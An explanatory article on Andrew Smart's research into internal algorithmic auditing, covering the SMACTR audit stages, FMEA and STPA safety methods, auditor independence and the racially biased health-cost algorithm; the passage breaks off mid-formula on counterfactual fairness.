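# Andrew Smart on internal algorithmic auditing and AI accountability

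## Andrew Smart and the five-stage internal audit

Andrew Smart is a research scientist at Google who studies the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) and its effects on society. In 2020 he and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, then a fellow at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include Google, were joint lead authors of a paper on internal algorithmic auditing. In an internal audit, employees of the organisation that builds a system check it against stated standards. The paper describes a five-stage procedure for doing this before launch, called SMACTR: Scoping, Mapping, Artifact Collection, Testing and Reflection.

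Smart came to the subject through cognitive science and safety engineering. He took two degrees at Lund University in Sweden, where, according to 2 Seas Agency's *Smart, Andrew*, he worked on using noise to improve memory and attention in children with ADHD. At New York University he analysed brain-imaging data from experiments on language. He then joined Honeywell Aerospace as a human factors researcher, studying how people use the equipment they operate, and later worked as a human factors engineer at the drug company Novartis and as a user researcher at Twitter. Google Research's *Andrew Smart* now lists him in its Responsible AI Impact Lab. He is also a doctoral student in philosophy in the MINT Lab research group, whose page *Andrew Smart* mentions his two popular books, one on idleness and one on robots and psychedelic drugs. The Org's *Andrew Smart* gives his university as the Australian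 National University.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) draws heavily on aviation and medical devices, two industries in which Smart had worked. Eight of its nine authors were at Google. Smart's earlier jobs may plausibly have influenced the paper, but this is unconfirmed, since the two lead authors contributed equally and the paper does not identify who wrote which parts.

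### The gap

Raji and colleagues define accountability as being answerable for a system, its behaviour and its possible effects. Because software is neither a moral nor a legal agent, this duty falls on the organisation that designs and deploys it. They also treat an AI product as part of a sociotechnical system, meaning the technology together with the people, organisations and social conditions in which it works. An AI system can pass every engineering test of reliability and still harm some of the people who use it, just as a power plant can produce electricity without interruption while polluting its surroundings.

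Much of the published checking of AI came from external audits, in which people outside the organisation examine a system and may see only its outputs. Such audits had successes. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, for example, found that commercial face-analysis programs made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. But outsiders usually arrive after launch, when the system has already affected people, and companies often protect their training data and intermediate models as trade secrets. An outsider may therefore be able to measure a difference in error rates but not trace it to a dataset or design decision.

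Raji and colleagues cite a count of at least 63 public and private initiatives that had issued principles for ethical AI. The companies had such principles but no procedure for applying them. A promise to avoid unfair bias, for example, doesn't specify which groups to test, who runs the tests or who may stop a launch. The paper proposes that an audit team inside the company use these principles, though vague, as its standard and follow the product through its development. Raji and colleagues concede that auditors who share an employer with the product team will find it hard to stay independent.

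Both parts of the problem persist in 2026. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026), a comparison of assurance frameworks, rates SMACTR as relatively mature on auditing. Two widely recognised policy instruments, the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST and the EU's assessment list for trustworthy AI, receive an audit score of zero because neither defines an audit method that someone could carry out.

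Outsiders' access has improved somewhat. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the roughly 615,000 lines of code that the social network X has published from its recommendation system. They found 13 places where the running code depends on a model, service, list or setting that X did not publish, and the components that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. EU law now also gives approved researchers access to some non-public platform data, which may include code. Bekavac and Mayer still divide existing audit methods into those for insiders with full access and those for outsiders who observe outputs. SMACTR is an insider method because it assumes that the engineers cooperate.

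### What the paper borrows

Commercial aviation has about one accident for every two million flights, and Raji and colleagues adopted several of its practices. One is the design checklist. They advise against yes/no questions, which invite people to tick boxes, and prefer to have engineers describe how they assessed a risk. Another is traceability, the practice of linking each requirement to its source and to the part of the design that meets it. This is difficult with AI because a team may not know where a large dataset came from, and can rarely say how a particular model weight relates to any requirement.

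The most important method the audit borrows is Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, or FMEA. NASA's engineering handbook describes it as a "bottom-up" technique in which the analyst looks at how each component could fail, then follows the failure through the system to see whether it leads to a hazard. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022), which adapts SMACTR for medicine, explains how the failures are scored. The analyst rates how severe a failure would be, how often it is likely to occur and how well existing safeguards would detect it in time, then combines the ratings into a risk priority number used to rank the failures.

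Liu and colleagues use the example of a real audit of a program that finds hip fractures on X-rays. The audit scored severity and occurrence from 1 to 4. An occurrence score of 4 meant several times a day, and 1 meant at most once in six months. A severity score of 4 meant possible injury or death along with an extreme loss of trust. The auditors left out detection because clinicians could not easily catch most of the failures, so nearly every risk would have had the same detection score. Liu and colleagues warn that the resulting number only ranks risks against each other and does not measure safety, and they advise against setting a cut-off at which a risk becomes acceptable. As far as Raji and colleagues knew in 2020, nobody had yet used FMEA to look for ethical risks in AI products at production scale.

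The idea of intended use comes from medical devices. A tongue depressor and a Popsicle stick are much the same piece of wood, but only the tongue depressor is a medical device, and US law bases the controls on a device's design on its intended use. Similarly, the same algorithm might identify cats or tumours, with very different consequences when it errs. Device makers must also keep a design history file, which holds the evidence that they followed the required steps, and a hazard analysis, which they update as new risks appear.

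The paper draws on financial auditing to argue that auditors of AI should have free access to the records and people they need. When companies began to automate their accounts in the 1950s, auditors kept working by hand and audited "around the computer". A fraud scandal and new legislation in the 1970s made it necessary to audit the computer systems directly, and internal financial auditors now typically have free access. External auditors who can only send queries to an AI model are, in effect, still auditing around the computer because they can't examine the system directly.

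The paper discusses a weakness in the comparison with these industries. Makers of aircraft and medical devices write down their requirements and verify the design against them. AI teams work in quick iterations, often without explicit requirements, so an internal auditor may have to reconstruct documents that an aviation auditor would expect to exist already.

### Two invented clients

Raji and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on hypothetical cases. An imaginary consultancy, Company X, has adopted five principles: transparency; justice, fairness and non-discrimination; safety and non-maleficence; responsibility and accountability; and privacy. It audits projects for two clients. Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc. wants photo booths that take a picture when the customer smiles. The other client wants a tool to screen for child abuse, similar to real systems that researchers had already studied at length.

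**Scoping.** The product team supplies its requirements document and confirms the principles that apply. The auditors write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, which covers how the system might change people's lives and how severe the harms could be. These are the first of the audit's artifacts, the paper's word for the documents that a stage requires or produces. The ethical review should draw on independent experts and members of marginalised groups, because developers build in assumptions they do not notice. The auditors have had little contact with the system at this stage, but the cases already differ in the severity of their possible harms. The booth might annoy or exclude some customers, whereas a bad screening tool could lead to a child's death or break up a family.

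In the **mapping** stage, the auditors work out who is involved in the product, interview them and begin the FMEA. This stage produces a stakeholder map, an overview of the engineering system and a report or transcripts of the interviews. The interviews matter because decisions that are each correct in their own limited context can combine to cause a failure, as the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whose work the paper relies on, has argued. Interviews can also reveal value judgements that engineers have expressed as numbers, such as whether a false alarm is worse than a miss.

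For the screening tool, that judgement is painful. False positives overwhelm the staff and may separate families that could have recovered. A false negative may leave a child injured or dead when someone could have intervened. With a given model, a stricter threshold for raising the alarm reduces false positives but increases false negatives. The booth fails people who do not smile in a way the model can detect, including some autistic people and customers from cultures with different norms about smiling.

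In the **Artifact Collection** stage, the auditors draw up a checklist of the documents they need, and the product and engineering teams supply them. The most important are model cards and datasheets. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). A model card is one or two pages long and covers a model's intended use and its performance, including differences between groups of people. A datasheet describes how a dataset was created and what it contains. If documents are missing, the auditors can write them or require the product team to do so.

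The booth's model card already existed, because one of the two examples in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* was a smile detector trained on CelebA, a public collection of about 200,000 face photographs. The card identifies a possible misuse, which is treating a smile as proof that someone is happy. The datasheet describes the composition of the training data, but the 2020 paper swaps the figures for skin tone. It lists CelebA as 14.2% lighter-skinned and 85.8% darker-skinned, while its source, *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019), gives 14.2% darker and 85.8% lighter. The figures for gender (58.1% female) and age (77.8% aged 45 or under) match. In a real audit, the error could lead engineers trying to balance the dataset to collect more photographs of lighter-skinned people, who are already the majority.

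Raji and colleagues describe no documents for the screening tool at this stage. That is a pity, because its datasheet would be the harder one to write. Whoever wrote it would have to explain how an agency gathered records about families and whether anyone had reviewed the ethics of doing so.

In the testing stage, the auditors use the FMEA to decide what to test first. They feed the smile detector inputs chosen to confuse it. They run the screening tool on profiles that vary in details correlated with membership of vulnerable groups, to find out whether the model has learned associations with race or social class. The paper calls this adversarial testing, using the term more broadly than its familiar sense of altering pixels too slightly for a human to notice. The results go into an ethical risk analysis chart, which combines the likelihood of each failure with its severity. Both products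 threaten privacy, since the screening tool handles data about children and the smile detector handles faces.

A chart for the booth might look like this. The ratings are illustrative and do not come from tests of a real product. A risk is high priority if one rating is high and the other is at least mid, low priority if one is low and the other is no more than mid, and mid priority otherwise.

| Failure (illustrative) | Likelihood | Severity | Priority |
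|---|---|---|---|
| Camera misses the smiles of darker-skinned customers | High | Mid | High |
| Camera misses smiles that differ from those in the training data | Mid | Mid | Mid |
| Booth keeps face images without consent | Low | High | Mid |
| Client treats smiles as a measure of happiness | Low | Mid | Low |
| Camera fires when nobody is smiling | Mid | Low | Low |

Outside evidence supports the first row. Khan and Stinson (2025) note that programs for recognising facial expressions tend to perform poorly for people of some races and skin colours. These programs also do worse on spontaneous expressions than posed ones, which could matter when friends are laughing in the booth. The severity column is relative, however. On the scale from the hip-fracture audit, a missed photograph would score the minimum, and a child left with a violent parent would score the maximum. Two teams could also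 fill in the same chart differently, and Liu and colleagues caution that FMEA has known problems with reproducibility and completeness.

The hip-fracture audit is one case, from medicine, but unlike the booth it is real, and it gives some idea of what this kind of testing can add. MobiHealthNews reported that the program outperformed human radiologists, but that further testing found mistakes that would prevent its safe use. Liu and colleagues show an example of such a mistake, an extremely obvious fracture that the program missed. An average accuracy score would not have revealed it.

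In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the principles from the scoping stage and finish the risk analysis. They work with the engineers to write a plan for reducing the risks. The documents from all five stages go into an algorithmic design history file, modelled on the one for medical devices, so that someone can later reconstruct who decided what and why. The audit team then condenses the file into a summary report for the company's leadership.

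For the booth, the plan might be to retrain the model on more varied faces and to treat a smile as a good pose for a photograph, not as a sign of the customer's mood. The automatic trigger would be off by default, and customers would give permission on the screen before the booth used it. The company would also tell them how it stores their images. With these changes, Company X could go ahead. Raji and colleagues say the screening tool project may stall or end, pending further inquiry into whether the use itself is ethical and whether the team can carry out a plan to reduce the risks.

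The two systems differ in the harm their errors can do after repairs. A booth that misses a smile can let the customer press a button, and anyone who dislikes the automatic trigger can leave it off. A family under investigation has no such option. More varied data might make the screening tool's errors fewer or fairer, but each remaining error could still be grave. The paper gives no rule for deciding which systems are acceptable. It leaves open how close to equal the error rates of different groups must be, but expresses the hope that ethics might one day have tolerances like those in safety engineering. It also sets aside the question of which systems need an audit. A company with a strong commercial interest in the screening tool could follow all five stages and still approve it.

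### The Borel-Cantelli argument

Approval covers one version of a product at one moment, and Raji and colleagues insist that safety work must continue after launch. They base this partly on probability theory, arguing that many tiny chances of failure add up in a complex system. If their sum grows without bound, the probability of catastrophe goes to one. They cite the Borel-Cantelli lemmas, two early twentieth-century results about long sequences of random events, and conclude that without continuous new measures against risk "disaster becomes inevitable".

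In the simplest case, every release of a product has the same chance of a serious failure, independent of the other releases. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the probability of at least one failure in 1,000 releases is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. It reaches 99% after about 4,600 releases and keeps approaching 100%. So the paper's claim holds in the long run if the risk is constant.

The lemmas allow a more hopeful conclusion than the paper suggests, because they cover two different situations. Under the second lemma, if the events are independent and their probabilities add up to infinity, as they do when the risk is constant, then with probability one infinitely many of the events occur. Under the first lemma, if the probabilities have a finite sum, then with probability one only finitely many occur, even if the events aren't independent. Suppose a team starts with a 1 in 1,000 risk of failure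 and halves it with every release. The risk never reaches zero, but the risks add up to only 1 in 500. The chance of any failure can't exceed that sum, so it is at most 0.2% however many releases there are.

The long-run chance of a failure depends on how fast the risk falls. If it goes from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, then 1 in 3,000, and so on, the sum of the risks still grows without bound, so a failure is eventually certain if the releases are independent. But the chance of at least one failure would not reach 63% until roughly 10⁴³⁴ releases, far more than any company will ever make.

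Independence is the more doubtful assumption for AI. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a system has a hidden flaw that would make every release fail. The releases' failure probabilities again add up to infinity, but the chance of ever seeing a failure remains 1 in 1,000. Machine-learning errors are often somewhat like this. Liu and colleagues define a failure mode as a tendency to malfunction under certain conditions, so that the same errors recur. If Company X kept retraining its smile detector on the same skewed photographs, each version would tend to fail the same customers.

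The paper's advice holds in a narrower form. A company that keeps releasing products, each with the same independent risk of failure, should expect a failure eventually. It can avoid one only by lowering the risk fast enough. If every version shares a flaw, the number of releases matters much less than whether anyone looks for that flaw. The FMEA and the adversarial tests are the parts of the audit designed to find it.

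## Whether a company can audit itself

Internal auditors work for the same company as the product team, so they share an interest with it. Raji and colleagues warn in their 2020 paper that an audit could become a way to manage the company's reputation. They advise auditors to stay mindful of their own biases and the organisation's, but this relies on people with a conflict of interest to police it themselves. They also point out that internal auditing is only one of several checks in industries that have long used it, such as aviation, finance and pharmaceuticals.

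Raji and colleagues favor using insiders mainly because employees can see the training data, question the engineers and recommend stopping a product before it reaches anyone. They also hope that a fixed procedure can make up for some of the independence that insiders lack. They cite surveys of tax compliance, which suggest that companies are more willing to respect an audit's results, and to pay in full, when the auditors follow an established method. The comparison is limited because tax inspectors do not work for the companies they audit.

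### Rules the company writes

SMACTR checks a product against the company's own principles, which the company can change. Google changed its principles in February 2025, dropping a list of applications it had promised not to pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. An auditor reviewing a weapons project could have cited that prohibition before the change, but would now have to argue about whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

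Raji and colleagues used company principles because AI had no formal standards that applied to everyone. Where a relevant law exists, it makes a firmer standard because the company can't rewrite it. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) suggest that an auditor of an advertising platform ask the narrower question of whether it violates the US Fair Housing Act's rules on disparate treatment, rather than simply whether it is biased.

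SMACTR also does not require the company to publish an audit or act on it. The summary report goes to the leadership, who can ignore it. According to the 2020 paper, though, the documents behind the report can help external auditors. A regulator with the full file could see who knew about a risk and when. But the regulator would first need the power to demand the file, which an internal procedure cannot grant.

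### Gebru and Mitchell

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, led Google's Ethical AI team together. Both had left the company by the end of February 2021.

The dispute began over a paper on the risks of large language models, which they had written with other researchers. Google managers told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. Gebru set conditions for doing so and wrote that if Google did not meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. In December 2020 Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said the paper had arrived for internal review only a day before its deadline and omitted relevant research.

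Google dismissed Mitchell the following February. The company said she had breached its policies by moving confidential business documents and other employees' private data outside its systems. Mitchell had publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru. According to press reports, she had been searching her work messages for evidence of discrimination against Gebru.

Raji, Xu and colleagues treat the episode as an example of a conflict of interest, noting that large language models later proved critical to Google's product plans. The episode is an imperfect test of internal auditing, since the dispute concerned a research paper and the two sides disagree about what happened. But even by Google's account, the company controlled what its ethics researchers could publish and whether they kept their jobs, and it would have much the same power over an internal auditor with an unwelcome finding.

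### Who chooses and pays the auditor

By 2022 Raji was at the University of California, Berkeley, and arguing for stronger outside checks. She and three co-authors at Stanford compared audit systems in fields such as finance, environmental protection, transport and health care. In the standard terms they use, a company carries out a first-party audit of its own product, a customer or its contractor carries out a second-party audit, and an ostensibly independent body carries out a third-party audit.

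Their evidence suggests that external auditors are not necessarily independent. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors were more accurate when a common fund paid them than when the firms they inspected did. Car owners who can choose their own inspectors tend to pick lenient ones. A study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before.

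AI has had similar problems. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. The auditors reviewed the documentation for one assessment but did not independently evaluate HireVue's data or models, and people had to sign a nondisclosure agreement to read the results. Raji, Xu and colleagues conclude that if a company picks, pays and instructs its outside auditor, and few actions are required after the audit, the audit may be no different from a first-party one.

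They propose that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditors, or that a central fund pay them. An oversight board could vet auditors and set rules on conflicts of interest, and a register would hold at least a summary of the results. They answer the objection that access would expose trade secrets by saying that every audit system in their survey gives auditors some confidential information. Companies could also let auditors test a model through a controlled interface instead of handing it over.

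Public bodies make mistakes too. NIST tested face-recognition programs for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. After the external audit by Buolamwini and Gebru, NIST found that some programs were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Raji, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence from other industries is selective. They still see value in internal audits but object to relying on them alone.

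There is also no settled definition of an audit. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved algorithmic audits or was directly relevant to them. They surveyed 152 of these people and interviewed ten industry leaders. They argue that without common standards, it is hard to verify a claim that a system has passed an audit, whoever conducted the audit.

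Their six recommendations include mandatory independent audits against defined standards, disclosure of key findings for peer review, and a role for the people most likely to be harmed. They also suggest evaluating the auditors, and perhaps accrediting them. The survey is a useful guide to what auditors think, but auditors would gain work if the law required audits. Raji co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent endorsements of her position.

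### SMACTR in a hospital

The hip-fracture audit shows what SMACTR's methods can find before a system reaches patients. The researchers had trained the program on X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. MobiHealthNews reported that they compared it with five radiologists and then tested it on images from Stanford University Medical Center in the US.

The audit revealed that the program had missed an obvious fracture and also had a more general problem. The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022) reports that the program's sensitivity, the share of real fractures it detects, fell at the threshold the researchers had chosen in advance.

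This is good evidence for the method, but it doesn't settle the question of independence. The researchers published their results in a medical journal, whereas a company's employees may need permission to do so. Liu and colleagues developed the medical version of SMACTR. The University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022) describes their proposal that developers and users share responsibility for audits and safety monitoring. A hospital sees how the program performs on its own patients, and the developer can trace the errors to the model or data.

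### Thirty people who do this work

Smart has continued to work on methods that insiders might use. He co-authored two studies led by Shalaleh Rismani, a researcher at McGill University who also worked at Google Research. For the first, *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people who assess or manage the social and ethical risks of AI at six companies. Eleven were researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers.

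Participants from four of the six companies said they had formal ethics reviews, but such reviews can be optional. The people who identify risks often sit outside the product team, so they are not rewarded for launching the product. This gives them some independence to report risks honestly, but they may have no authority to make the team change anything. One ethics analyst said of the job, "It's work that can inhibit the bottom line and a product launch."

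The interviewer then introduced FMEA, using a car tyre as the example, and a second safety method, System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), using a new surgical technique. Each explanation took about five minutes, followed by ten minutes of discussion. Participants liked the structure that both methods offered. They worried that FMEA overlooks the social setting, and one researcher said you can't tell whether some risks are "10% likely, 90% likely". STPA seemed better at including people and their values, but it would require more cooperation between teams. A product manager thought companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person" to use such methods.

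These were first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering, so they can't show whether either method reduces harm. Rismani and colleagues also think that either method might make a program that classifies people by gender marginally safer, but that even with more training, people couldn't use it to decide whether anyone should automate that task. SMACTR has the same limitation when applied to the child-abuse screening tool.

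### Following one hazard through STPA

While FMEA examines parts or steps one at a time, STPA looks for hazards in how the parts of a system, including people, control and interact with each other. Leveson and a colleague developed STPA because software and people can cause accidents through their interactions even when no component has broken.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, illustrate the basic terms with a roof repair. The loss to avoid is a worker's death, and the hazard is a steep, unprotected edge. The builders can put a fence on this roof but not on the neighbour's, so the neighbour's roof lies outside the system boundary.

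Rismani, Shelby and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to text-to-image programs in the second study with Smart, *Beyond the ML Model* (2023). They interviewed eight people who had developed or evaluated such programs, or managed their release, and held workshops with 15 artists. One hazard they identified was a training dataset that contains harmful content.

The analysis begins with what people could lose. The researchers linked this hazard to losses of accessibility, quality and reputation. They then drew a diagram of who controls what, in which instructions go down and feedback should come back up. A responsible-AI team tells the product team what to filter out of the data, the product team designs the filters and sets their thresholds, and an automated filter processes the data.

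Next, the analyst asks what would happen if each instruction was missing, wrong or badly timed. One answer was that the responsible-AI team could send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to build the filters. In STPA, this is an unsafe control action. A full description includes who acts, what they do, how it goes wrong, in what circumstances, and which hazards it could cause. Late requirements could lead to harmful content, poor-quality data and a dataset that represents too few kinds of people.

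The last step is to work out how this could happen. In an invented example, the product team brings its schedule forward without telling the responsible-AI team, which keeps working to the old date. Everyone involved may be competent, and the filter may work exactly as specified. The remedy would be a rule that filtering can't start until the requirements have arrived, and a duty to report schedule changes.

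The researchers repeated both analyses at three stages of development and use:

| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the image model with content filters | 14 | 16 |
| Using the program to plan a film | 11 | 9 |

Both methods revealed that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words. These words often come from marginalised groups, so the program might not recognise words that artists from those groups use. But in the analysis of training data, only STPA revealed problems in how the teams dealt with each other.

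The totals are weak evidence of how good the analyses were. The lists were incomplete, none of the researchers had ten years of experience in safety engineering, and they had no way to check predictions of failures that had not happened. The study does show that the work does not take long, since each analysis of one stage took the lead author only 10 to 12 hours.

The late requirements are an example of what an external auditor can miss. Someone testing the finished program might notice harmful images but could not know that one team had written to another too late. Companies usually keep such matters confidential. But most of what the researchers needed came from talking to people, and an outside auditor with the right to interview staff could do the same.

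### What to look for

Since STPA starts from a list of losses, it can overlook a harm that nobody thought to include. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, with Smart among the authors, offer a broader starting list. They found 85 papers in a computing database and added 125 sources from citations and other searches. After excluding 38, they had 172, from which they derived five kinds of harm:

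- Representational harms reinforce demeaning or narrow beliefs about a group. For example, an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" disproportionately returned pictures of Black women.
- Allocative harms deprive people of money, services or opportunities. A hiring program may favour men's résumés, and a child-abuse screening tool may amplify existing bias against poor parents.
- Quality-of-service harms occur when a product works worse for some groups, as when a photo booth misses the smiles of darker-skinned customers.
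- Interpersonal harms damage relations between people. Examples are online stalking and the sharing of explicit images without consent.
- Social system harms affect society as a whole, for example by increasing inequality or spreading misinformation.

One product can cause several of these harms at once. An auditor who tested the photo booth only for accuracy across skin tones would have covered one of the five kinds of harm. The sources were mostly academic and Western, however, and Shelby and colleagues warn that any fixed list can discourage people from imagining harms not on it.

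### What companies and outsiders publish

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared what developers and outsiders publish about seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. The study covered 186 reports developers released with new models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from third parties. A source scored 0 on a topic if it reported no evaluation and 3 if it gave enough detail for a reader to understand the evaluation properly. The average score was 0.77 for developers and 2.64 for third parties.

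The method probably exaggerates this gap. The researchers found third-party papers by searching for evaluations of each topic, so each paper in the sample had something to report, while a developer's report scored zero on every topic it left out. The scores also measure how much detail a source gives, not whether the evaluation was sound. A company may also run tests that it never publishes.

The trend over time is stronger evidence, because each developer is compared with its own earlier reports. Meta described its bias evaluations in detail for early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Reports from Google and Anthropic showed similar declines, although Google's average of 1.30 was still the highest among the 16 developers sampled. One employee of a for-profit developer told the researchers that companies often run evaluations only when doing so helps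 them win customers or improve business results, or when "regulation forces us".

Third parties can't fill all the gaps. Only about 8% of developers' release reports covered the labour of labelling data and moderating content, and third parties published almost nothing about it. They can't find out who did the work, or on what terms, unless the developer tells them. Reuel and colleagues therefore want laws that require developers to disclose such information, and more support for independent evaluators.

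A government could place its own evaluators inside AI companies, where they would have an insider's access without depending on those companies for their jobs. They might still grow lenient through familiarity, like the inspectors in the supplier audits. Moving them between companies might help, though they would lose some of their knowledge of each company's systems.

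## What an audit of the model alone misses

An auditor with full access to a model can still miss a serious fault by checking the model only against the target its developers chose. This happened with an algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and the health systems treated the prediction as a measure of how much care they needed.

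Smart co-wrote two papers that discuss this algorithm, one from 2020 on how teams define the problem a model should solve and one from 2024 on how to explain a model's output. His papers on data, racial categories and justification mostly use other examples or argue in general terms, so applying them to this algorithm goes beyond their own claims.

### A score that predicted cost

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied the algorithm at a large academic hospital, using records from 2013 to 2015. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White. The hospital's programme gave people with complex illnesses more attention from nurses and extra primary care appointments. Patients with risk scores in the top 3% were automatically identified for enrolment. If a patient's score was lower but still above the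 55th percentile, their doctor considered whether the programme would help.

At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The researchers then simulated a selection without this gap by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

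The algorithm did not use race. It took a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, and predicted the patient's total medical cost for the following year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, for example, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. An auditor who compared the predictions with the developer's target would have found little wrong.

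Comparing average costs would not have revealed the problem either. Black patients in the sample cost more than white patients, at $8,442 a year against $7,540, but they also had more illnesses. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues note that poverty can still make it hard to travel to a clinic or take time off work. Doctors' prejudices and patients' distrust of the health system may also reduce the care that Black patients receive.

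Optum, the company that developed the algorithm, objected that one health system had used a cost predictor incorrectly. Massive Science's *Is artificial intelligence worsening COVID-19's toll on Black Americans?* reports that Obermeyer agreed the algorithm predicted cost without racial bias, but replied that "everyone was very obviously using it to predict risk". The fault lay in what hospitals used the prediction for, not in how accurately the model predicted cost.

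### Drawing the problem

In *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (2020), Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, including Smart, trace the failure to the developers' causal assumption that patients with greater needs would have spent more on health care in the past, whatever their background. Martin and colleagues think that Black patients could probably have prevented the mistake if they had helped to define the problem. This is plausible but untested. A literature search might also have prevented it, since researchers had known about the spending gap for at least two decades, according to Obermeyer and colleagues.

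The method they propose, community-based system dynamics, involves the people a system affects in modelling the problem. The participants learn to use the modelling tools themselves instead of only answering a researcher's questions. One tool is the causal loop diagram, in which arrows connect causes to effects. A plus sign on an arrow means the two quantities move in the same direction, other things being equal, and a minus sign means they move in opposite directions. A loop with an even number of minus signs, or none, reinforces a change, while a loop with an odd number counteracts it.

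Martin and colleagues use lending as their example and do not draw a diagram for the health-care algorithm. One for cost and need might contain these two loops:

- Care received → (+) recorded cost → (+) risk score → (+) place on the programme → (+) care received.
- Care received → (−, after a delay) severe illness → (+) emergency treatment → (+) recorded cost → (+) risk score → (+) place on the programme → (+) care received.

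In the first loop, a person who cannot easily reach a clinic has low medical costs, gets a low score and is left out of the programme, so they continue to receive little care. The second loop eventually counteracts the first, because the untreated illness worsens until emergency treatment raises the person's costs and score. By then, they have already had the crisis that the programme should have prevented.

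These loops are hypotheses. They fit the finding that Black patients had relatively high emergency and dialysis costs, but the study did not measure whether low scores led to later illness. Drawing the loops at least makes their assumptions easier to dispute. For instance, someone might object that joining the programme can raise recorded costs by increasing patients' use of primary care.

A companion paper by the same team, *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (2020), is about what designers include in their picture of a problem and what they leave out. The abstraction boundary is the line between the two. To show why it matters, Martin and colleagues turned their lending diagram into equations. The number of borrowers at time t, for example, is

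O(t) = O₀ + ∫₀ᵗ (r − p − f) ds

where O₀ is the starting number, r is the rate at which people receive loans, p the rate at which they pay them off and f the rate at which they default.

They simulated 20 years of lending to two groups, the first with an 80% chance of repaying and the second with a 60% chance. In year 10 the lender either halved the minimum credit score or gave people with lower scores more time to repay. Both policies raised the lender's profits by almost the same amount. More time to repay improved both groups' credit scores, especially the second group's, but halving the minimum score widened the gap between the groups.

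Martin and colleagues suggest that the lower minimum disadvantaged the second group. Yet their curves were almost the same with no change in policy, so the gap was widening anyway. The numbers are also illustrative, not from a real lender. The simulation does show that a lender looking only at profit could not tell the two policies apart.

### Where the data came from

Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues argue in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (2021) that teams should develop datasets as carefully as software, with documents for each stage from requirements to maintenance. A requirements document for the health-care data would have had to define "need" and explain why cost could represent it. However, such documents do not guarantee good practice. In a later project described on Smart's Google Research page, researchers adapted datasheets for health data and found that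 people used such documents inconsistently despite incentives to adopt them.

Benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, also reflect someone's choices. In *Bringing the People Back In* (2020), Denton, Hanna and colleagues, again including Smart, call for research into how and why people created benchmark datasets, so that others can contest the values built into them. In one health care benchmark, the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used risk algorithms, including the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied, by how accurately they predicted cost, so a developer that wanted a good result had a reason to keep cost as the target.

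*Discipline and Label* (2024), by Smart, Wang and colleagues, is a history of data annotation, the work of labelling examples for AI models. They argue that annotation often imposes social categories from rich Western countries on workers elsewhere, and can treat changing categories as fixed. Their criticism applies less directly to the health-care algorithm because its target came from insurance records, not from annotators. But the researchers who tested it for bias had to sort patients by race.

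### Changing a patient's race

In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Hanna, Denton and colleagues, including Smart, argue that fairness research usually treats race as a fixed attribute of a person, when it is a social category that institutions and relations between people produce. Race also has several dimensions. For example, how people identify themselves may differ from how a doctor sees them, and segregation affects which clinics are nearby.

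The hospital study used patients' self-reported race, which was enough to reveal a large disparity but not to separate the effects of a doctor's prejudice from those of distance or distrust. Simple racial categories can therefore help detect unfairness even if they explain little about its causes.

One popular test asks what a model would have predicted if the same person had been of another race. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) made this idea precise in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if

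P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

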